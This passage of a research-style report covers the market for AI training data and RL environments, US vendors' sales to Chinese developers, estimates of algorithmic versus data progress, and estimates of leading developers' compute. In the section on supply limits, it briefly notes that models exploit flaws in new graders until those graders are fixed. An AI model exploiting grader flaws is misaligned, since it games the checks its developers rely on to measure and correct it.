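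Estimates of the whole market for 2026 run from $2.6 billion to as much as $70 billion. The lower figure is too small, because the vendors in the table alone add up to about $5 billion. Contrary Research reaches the higher figure by assuming that half of the almost $700 billion in capital spending by the five largest American cloud companies is for compute, and that data spending equals 10 to 20 percent of that half. But most of that capital spending is not part of an AI developer's budget, and the 10 to 20 percent figure comes from the head of Turing, which sells data.

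The price of a single item depends heavily on its quality. According to Barber and Denain, one task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack costs about $300,000. The blogger bayesiansapien (2026), summarising the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have bought some single environments for over $10 million each. Pay also varies widely. In August 2026 Surge's hiring subsidiary advertised $75 to $150 an hour for engineers, doctors, lawyers and finance specialists. Dias, a journalist who mapped the industry, reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (2026) that workers in Brazil who do small labelling jobs average less than $2 an hour.

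Developers still spend far more on compute than on data. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Anthropic's compute then cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. If Anthropic spent $1 billion a year on environments, six months of them would have cost about 8 percent of that $5.93 billion. Including other human data would raise the share.

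Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments, estimates that the compute used to train a model on each task costs about $2,400, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, and training on them would cost between $1.2 billion and $12 billion in compute. A developer that saves money by buying bad tasks can therefore waste a larger sum on compute.

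### What limits the supply

Data costs much less than compute, so developers would buy much more of it if they could get it at the same quality. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts is not very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Contractors may use a chatbot to write tasks that are supposed to draw on their own knowledge. Copies of websites made for training are often so full of bugs that a model learns nothing useful from them. A new grader usually needs many rounds of fixes before models stop exploiting its flaws.

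A model also learns little from a task it can already solve most of the time, so developers need harder tasks, which fewer people can write. ChinaTalk notes that this gives vendors a reason to sell each product to as many customers as possible before it loses its value. Making good data also takes compute, because vendors now use AI models to produce data and to grade attempts. Mercor's chief executive says the company spends more on tokens than on its staff.

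Some developers have sources of data that others cannot easily buy. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail and can study how hundreds of millions of people use them, though Kourabi and Patel think internal politics has slowed the company. Google has also made it harder for others to copy Gmail for use in training.

### Sales to Chinese developers

In August 2026 Forbes published an investigation by Anna Tong into American data vendors that supply both American and Chinese companies. Its documents show that Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing work with Chinese companies including Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance, according to *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* in the magazine's Bosnian edition, Forbes BiH. Some of the contracts are for off-the-shelf datasets, which a vendor makes once and sells to several customers. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips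 to China but hardly affect this trade in data.

Forbes put the spending of the six largest Chinese developers on American data vendors at about $500 million a year. This figure is rough because, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got it from two data-labelling entrepreneurs who had worked it out from market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Mercor gets about 2 percent of its revenue from Chinese developers, or some $40 million a year at its current rate, and AfterQuery gets at least $50 million, about half of its total. The other vendors would need to sell about $400 million between them for the estimate to be right. That is possible, since ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies in the trade, but the published sales figures add up to far less than $500 million.

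Kourabi and Patel believe that access to American environments explains much of the improvement in Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, two Chinese models from 2025, but they offer no test that separates the effect of the environments from that of other changes. A more certain benefit is that Chinese developers can avoid training on bad data by buying products that American developers have already tried. American developers can pay four or five times as much for exclusive rights, but the vendor still learns from the work and can build something similar for the next customer.

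Chinese developers make much of their data themselves. When Lambert visited the leading Chinese companies in 2026, he found almost no data industry like the American one. Researchers told him that the data on sale was often poor and that they spent a lot of their own time building environments. ByteDance and Alibaba have their own labelling teams. Investors are trying to build up the industry, and one Chinese rival to Surge reached a valuation of $1 billion with only $30 million in orders, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*.

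Dagher argues that Washington should stop the American sales. The Justice Department already bars companies from selling Americans' personal data to China in bulk, but its rule doesn't cover data that isn't about individuals, which includes most training data. Dagher wants a new rule that covers custom training data but exempts anything publicly available, and expects it to be easier to enforce than most because vendors have only a handful of large customers. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, has said that vendors who want US government contracts must stop working for Chinese developers. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, replied that companies on both sides trade because of cost and quality, and that a ban would make both pay more. Dagher accepts that some data would still get through, but thinks China would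 have to use scarce compute and labour to replace the rest.

### Why outsiders see so little of it

A dataset can pass from one company to another without the factory orders, buildings and power supplies that reveal a large stock of chips. Developers do not usually name their data suppliers, and vendors promise to keep their customers secret. Surge's hiring site, Data Annotation, does not mention Surge. A Dutch research group, SOMO, found almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling, and linked at least 30 of them to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes how some of the work then passes through further subsidiaries in other countries.

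Even the people who do the work may not know what it is for. Dias found a project called "Spoofy Doo" that paid Egyptians $50 to make videos resembling security-camera footage, without mentioning the customer. Workers often have to sign agreements not to talk about such jobs. Environment companies do not always know how developers use their products either, and developers build some of the best data themselves, so it never reaches a vendor.

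Data suppliers' published revenue gives only a loose idea of what labelled data developers have. Contrary Research puts Scale AI's 2024 revenue at $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel put it at more than $1.4 billion. Even the correct figure would not show how good the data was. Labelled data has no common unit like the FLOP, and a thousand tasks with careless graders may be worth less than ten good ones. So when a new model does better with the same compute, outsiders struggle to tell whether its developer found a better algorithm or bought better data.

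## How much of the progress comes from better algorithms?

Researchers usually approach this question through a broader measure, software progress, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Software progress includes gains from better data as well as gains from better algorithms, which are called algorithmic progress. Published estimates of software progress in language models range from about 3 to 60 times a year, and the evidence for all of them is weak.

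The growth of effective compute depends heavily on how fast software improves. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If software also becomes 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, and if it becomes 10 times as efficient, about 50-fold.

### How researchers measure software progress

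The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this in 2020 for AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019, matching AlexNet took one forty-fourth of the compute used to train it in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 15 months.

The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on which accuracy level the researcher picks. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed to train a model whose first guess is right on 60 percent of images, close to AlexNet's accuracy, halved every 7.7 months. For 88 percent, it halved about every three weeks. Few models are that accurate, so a single efficient one can make the estimated trend very steep.

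The alternative is to fit one formula to many models at once. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues did this for language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), long the standard estimate. They started from a scaling law like DeepMind's and multiplied both parameters and tokens by an efficiency factor that grows at a steady rate, so that a billion tokens in 2020 count for more than a billion tokens in 2015. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a roughly 3-fold reduction each year and 22,000-fold over the whole period.

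This data ended before reasoning models appeared and covered only pre-training. For newer models, Ho and colleagues replaced the loss with the capability scores behind the Capabilities Index, and used this formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. Estimating k requires models with the same software and different amounts of compute. Only three such families had enough data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, on the paper's original scale, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. That yearly rise is equivalent to using e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. Using k from Llama 2 alone gives about 4 times a year, and using k from Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20. A lower k implies that compute helps less and that software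 accounts for more of the improvement.

In 2026 Ho reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI and made a best guess that algorithmic progress across all of training, including post-training, is 10 times a year, but said this number might change from day to day. Nobody has measured the post-training part properly, because developers publish very little about the compute they use for it. A simple comparison suggests a lower figure for pre-training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far better on MMLU, and Ho calculates that this implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year.

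### Catching up with a level already reached

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, asked the narrower question of how fast the compute that others need to reach a capability falls once one developer has reached it. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, and for each group drew a line through the models that had set a new low for training compute. On the median line, compute fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average with weights that Scher chose by judgement gave a factor of nearly 60 a year.

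Developers who are catching up have an easier task because they know that the goal is possible, may have learned some of the leader's methods, and can train on a stronger model's outputs. Scher's figures leave out the compute that went into that stronger model. They also leave out the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer, which offsets some of the apparent saving in training.

The results at individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. Grok 3 set the starting point at one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that level about a week later with much less compute, by outside estimates. Algorithms don't improve that much in a week, so xAI had probably used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient software. After a critic raised this, Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16.

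| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95 percent interval) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training, by capability score | 6 times | 1 to 50 (across three Llama families) |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All of training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80 percent interval) |
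| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times, with an overall view of 20 | 2 to 200 (80 percent interval) |

### Why the statistical estimates may be wrong

The 2024 formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed how this could distort the result. Developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small tests. Suppose a developer with excellent algorithms can lead the market with modest data and stops there, while a rival with worse algorithms uses far more data to keep up. Data then seems to make little difference among the released models, so the formula attributes nearly all the improvement from year to year to algorithms, and the estimate is too high. If the developers with the best algorithms also use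 the most data, the estimate is too low.

The error could be large. When researchers change only the amount of data in an experiment, the exponent on data is about 0.37, as in the formula Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to DeepMind's results. In the historical data it was about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. A requirement that seemed to halve every eight months would instead halve every six years. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho's team had attributed the gap to the size of the models in its data.

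Ho accepts that the objection may be devastating for the 2024 paper but still thinks software improves severalfold each year, because methods with different assumptions give estimates of that size. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also guessed in 2025 that the improvement was about fourfold a year. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because Scher and both of Ho's teams relied on Epoch AI's data about models.

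### Algorithms that gain with scale

Whitfill recommends experiments, in which the researcher decides what changes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran some at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), to find out which algorithms had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common design for language models before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory as it goes.

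The team first changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network represents word order, and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes cut compute by less than half. Multiplied together, the separate savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicted a gain of 21.7 times, but a model with all the changes gained only 7.9 times. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better text and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76 times, which left a gap of 290 times.

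The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. Increasing compute tenfold removed about 19 percent of the transformer's excess loss and 14 percent of the LSTM's, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. In the first version of the paper, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. The current version puts these ratios at 7.9 and 29, at two loss levels that correspond to roughly the same amounts of compute. A transformer with components from 2017 improved with scale almost exactly as fast as a modern one.

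The benefit of switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute to Chinchilla's also grew with scale. According to a formula in the paper, switching was equivalent to having about 1.2 times the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18 times at 10²⁴ FLOP. This helps explain why developers took two years to notice the mistake in Kaplan's rule.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they give for a notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, they calculated each change's share by comparing the logarithms of the gains.

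| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72 percent |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16 percent |
| All other changes, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 times | 12 percent |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100 percent |

Two changes whose benefits grow with scale therefore account for 88 percent of the extrapolated log gain. The figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times the total. The gap could come from better data, smaller innovations that the team didn't test, or errors in either figure.

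The main weakness is the extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team extended a line across about five orders of magnitude, where a small error in the slope greatly changes the result. Making the difference between the two slopes 25 percent smaller or larger changed the total to 485 or 35,860 times. The LSTM may also have underperformed because researchers have spent years learning to tune large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Someone could test much of this directly by training larger LSTMs. At full speed, 1,000 H100s could perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in under four hours, though an LSTM would take far longer because it has to process tokens in order.

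The general finding is more reliable than the exact numbers. The two changes still accounted for most of the progress in the team's variations, and researchers had already found in 2021 that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs in speech recognition. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a similar pattern from tests at the University of Chicago. Three changes that help at any size reduced the compute needed about 3.5-fold on a reduced copy of GPT-2, compared with published gains of 10 to 50 times for the transformer at large scale. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, seemed unimportant when researchers tried it on small models in 2019 but became crucial in large ones.

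Gundlach's team may have understated the effect. It treated mixtures of experts as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found sevenfold and twentyfold gains, both of which grew with compute.

### What happens if compute stops growing

An algorithm that gains with scale makes software progress partly a result of compute growth. The usual model treats capability as effective compute, A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme alternative:

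capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A doubles capability in the usual model, but in this one it has no effect unless T also rises.

The real world is somewhere between the two. Using the first version of Gundlach's results, Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. In that case, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain would have come from the transformer, which developers can adopt only once.

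Measured progress also depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models that use no new algorithms. The models' efficiency grows 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but is always twice that of an ordinary transformer. A researcher using the LSTM baseline could therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress for years even if nobody discovered a new algorithm.

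### The case that it is mostly data

Gundlach's experiments kept the training text the same, so they couldn't measure gains from better data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that better data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks Millidge makes the best case for this view. Early models learned from almost raw web pages, while newer ones learn from heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks that benchmarks test. Developers also spend billions on labelled data, which suggests that it helps. Microsoft's small Phi models, which trained on a lot of synthetic text, scored well for their size.

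Ho also compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If software efficiency grew tenfold each year, the later model's software would have to be about a million times as efficient, yet the two networks have broadly similar designs. Ho thinks data and scale both help explain the gap, but isn't sure they explain all of it, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

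The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe and nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They trained models on combinations of the recipes and texts, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

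Multiplying those figures gives 44 times, but the newest recipe with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest recipe with the oldest data, a gain of 1.57 times a year. The gains overlap, as Gundlach's did, so the 12-fold gain from data applies only when the recipe is held fixed.

The test is also weak evidence about frontier models. Small models benefit a lot from careful filtering because they have little capacity, while a large model can learn from a great deal of mediocre text. Many improvements to model design made larger runs possible by preventing crashes or saving memory, so a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP barely measures their benefit. Patel and Han also left out synthetic text and expert-written data, and including them might have increased the share of progress attributed to data.

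The estimate also depends on how researchers measure capability. Better data can raise a benchmark score a lot while hardly changing how well a model predicts a fixed set of ordinary text. The 2024 estimate of 3 times a year was based on prediction, so it missed most of this gain, whereas Ho's 10 times and Scher's 16 to 60 times include it. Better data therefore probably explains part of the difference between the estimates.

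Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat, a small open project by the engineer Andrej Karpathy, now matches it for $73. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from code that uses the chips more fully. These factors are guesses by someone who has never trained a language model, but they show how several moderate gains can multiply into a large one.

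### Dividing the credit

Most progress at the frontier seems to have come from compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They estimated how much each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark, depended on its compute, its release date and its developer. Compute explained 77 percent of the best model's performance in the first part of the period and 88 percent in the last part. Between early 2023 and late 2024, software improvements shared by all developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or a little over 3-fold a year.

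The frontier result relies on guesses about secret training runs. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two best models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷, about 20 times the 2 × 10²⁶ that other outsiders suppose. If the lower figure is right, compute accounts for less of the progress.

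Software matters more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Microsoft was the most efficient, and judging by its Phi models, much of its advantage probably came from data.

Even with perfect records, nobody could give each input a fixed percentage of the credit, because the split depends on the order of the changes. If a developer switches from an LSTM to a transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP and then scales up, the switch is credited with about an 8-fold gain and the extra compute with everything that follows. If the developer scales up first and switches at 10²² FLOP, the same switch is credited with a gain of hundreds of times. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* averaged over the possible orders and credited about 45 percent of progress in image classification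 to compute, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to larger datasets. This average is a reasonable convention, but it can't show what would have happened if one input had stopped growing.

The boundary between compute and algorithms is unclear. Byrnes imagines a developer that buys more chips, which then spend more time waiting for one another, so useful work falls from 60 to 40 percent of peak speed. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60 percent. The developer may count this as a 1.5-fold software gain, while an outsider who counts chips has already included it under compute.

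Historical data can't resolve these questions because the inputs grew together. A newer model nearly always has more compute, better data and newer algorithms than an older one, so a formula that gives more credit to one input and less to another can fit the data almost as well. Researchers get a clear comparison only in the rare cases where one input changes alone, as in the Llama families.

This uncertainty affects forecasts of whether AI systems could speed up their own development without more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated this process and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of runs. It occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome,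 more than knowing all the other inputs together. The most useful evidence would come from training models at the current scale with old and new algorithms on old and new data, which only the leading developers have the compute to do.

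## How much compute do the leading developers have?

At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute each had between about 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Some of the true figures could be a third lower or 50% higher. The five are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). The estimates include all chips, owned or rented, that a developer can use for research, training or answering customers.

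| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90 percent range, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 million | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Electric power that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
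| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the division's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 million | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | SpaceX's statements about its two main sites |

The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which has a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI than the announcement. Epoch AI calculates each range by randomly drawing a plausible value for every uncertain input, working out the total and repeating this many times. Nine in ten of the results fall inside the range. OpenAI's and DeepMind's ranges overlap too much for outsiders to tell which had more compute, but Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI.

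### Their share of the world's chips

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still in transit or waiting for installation. About 16 million were running if a chip takes three months to go into service, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' total of roughly 6.1 million is 38 percent of the higher figure and about half of the lower one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI alone at 10 to 15 percent. Cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts use much of the rest.

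The companies that own AI compute are often not the ones that use it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use, so a list of owners would leave out two of the most capable developers.

Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. OpenAI's has grown about fourfold a year. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers together hold a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

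### How 1.9 gigawatts became 1.7 million chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total electric power over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate how many chips that could run, outsiders need to know how much power each chip uses. An H100 uses about 1,275 watts including its share of the server around it, and about 1,450 when its share of the building's other computing equipment is added. If OpenAI had only H100s, 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million of them at 1,450 watts each.

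But Nvidia began selling a more efficient generation of chips, called Blackwell, around the end of 2024. One Blackwell chip, the GB200, uses about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s, or about 830 watts for each H100-equivalent. A fleet of only GB200s would amount to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, so the estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips.

OpenAI has not published its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling about three months earlier, which gives 148 chips of the H100's generation for every 100 GB200s. Together they draw 424 kilowatts and are equivalent to 401 H100s, or 1.06 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 1.9 gigawatts would power 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The full model also includes some older chips and allows for errors in each number. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or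 about 1.1 kilowatts each.

The biggest uncertainty is what OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts includes. Epoch AI thinks it is 90 percent likely to cover only computing equipment, in which case the calculation holds. If it also includes cooling and other losses, OpenAI had only a little over 1 million H100-equivalents.

Company accounts provide a separate check, because outsiders can divide a developer's cloud spending by the rental price of a chip. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which suggests an annual rate of about $3.6 billion at the end of 2024. At $1.95 an hour, renting one H100-equivalent costs about $17,000 a year, so Anthropic had around 209,000. The same method gives OpenAI 1.64 million at the end of 2025, very close to the estimate based on its power. For the end of 2024, however, it gives 506,000, compared with 384,000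 from power, so the close match a year later may be partly luck.

The main evidence for Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small. More than half of Anthropic's power probably went to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does less work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell. Epoch AI estimates that the mixture provides the equivalent of 865 Nvidia H100 chips per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents in total. Spending figures suggest a lower total, since Anthropic spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI but had nearly 75 percent as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, and Amazon's and Google's chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's, which could explain the difference.

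### Developers inside larger companies

Compute is hardest to estimate for DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs because they share chips with their parent companies. Outsiders know a fair amount about how many chips Google and Meta buy, but very little about who uses them inside each company.

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly three quarters of them its own TPU chips and the rest from Nvidia. About 3.4 million were probably running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025 went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders such as Anthropic and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half. That averages to 46 percent of the running chips, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Both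 guesses could easily be wrong, since plausible values run from 20 to 61 percent for the cloud half and from 40 to 81 percent for the other. This uncertainty explains most of the range of 1 to 2.5 million for DeepMind's total.

The evidence behind these percentages is indirect. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mainly shared AI research, nearly as much as OpenAI's whole research and development budget. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40 percent of Google's compute. That would leave little for Google's other needs, including answering ordinary Gemini users. It is also unclear whether a model that improves search results counts as DeepMind's work or as Google's ordinary business.

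Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.7 million were running. It uses many of them to recommend posts and advertisements, which bring in over $200 billion a year. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but capital spending includes buildings and ordinary servers, so the statement doesn't show how Meta divides its AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the AI division gets between a third and four fifths of the chips, based partly on offhand remarks on a podcast, and calls its estimate "vibe-sy".

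The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because nearly all of its chips were in the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres near Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX, a listed company, publishes a good deal about both. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had about 230,000 Nvidia chips and Colossus 2 had 110,000 more powerful ones, for a total of 554,000 H100-equivalents. The main uncertainties are how much compute SpaceXAI rented elsewhere and whether a second batch of chips at Colossus 2 was already running on 31 December.

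### Counting from sales records and satellite images

Analysts estimate who owns the chips by starting with the financial accounts of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five biggest customers make up about half of its data-centre sales, so analysts divide that half among the largest cloud companies according to their capital spending. Epoch AI (2026) attributes all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group because it has found no sign of large sales abroad.

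Data centres are harder to hide than contracts, so researchers at Epoch AI look for them in satellite images. They search for newly cleared land and then for the AI servers' cooling equipment, which is too big to fit indoors. They found an Amazon data centre in Madison County, Mississippi, by comparing its buildings with those of a known Amazon site in Indiana. Public permits help to confirm each site's capacity. The first version of their database, in November 2025, covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the compute delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

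In the same records, the largest data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and the maximum has since doubled about every seven months. The maximum power per site has doubled more slowly, about every ten months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Because Huawei discloses little, Epoch AI used satellite images to study the company's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has very few cooling towers. Modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, and so need more cooling. The northern buildings therefore probably don't contain many powerful AI chips, and the researchers left them out.

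In the other two zones they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment. They used the type, size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much heat the units could remove. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so they could then estimate that the computers inside draw up to 286 megawatts. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish report on the study, mentions two checks on that figure. The site's electrical substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230.

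The researchers then checked which buildings were working. One satellite image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured traces around the cooling fans, which appear when a fan is spinning because the camera records different colours at slightly different moments. Three of the four buildings showed such signs by August 2026. A local government notice in September suggested that the fourth was finished but not yet in use.

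Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, puts the three working buildings at 170 megawatts and all four at 216, well under the 286 that the cooling could support. The estimate is lower because local reports said only about 76 percent of the area's server racks were in use. To identify the chips, the researchers assumed that Huawei had filled each building with whatever it was selling four months earlier. That gave them an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs provide roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the older chips bring the total to 81,000. The 105,000 would be about a ninth of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which seems reasonable for one of the company's largest sites.

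Colossus 2, the world's largest site, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Estimates for Horinger range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Horinger is unlikely to catch up soon. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, a year after Colossus 2 reaches about 1.8 million.

Outsiders can't convert power to compute at the same rate for every site. Horinger's chips take about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, nearly twice as much as OpenAI's, so someone who used OpenAI's ratio would credit the site with about 155,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. China has plenty of electricity, so counting only its power capacity makes it look closer to the United States in compute than it is.

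The 7 percent figure compares single sites and does not measure China's overall share of compute. Two other Chinese campuses, at Ulanqab and Wuhu, may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and developers who use such sites can also rent chips abroad. Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones despite the gap in compute.

### Growth in 2026

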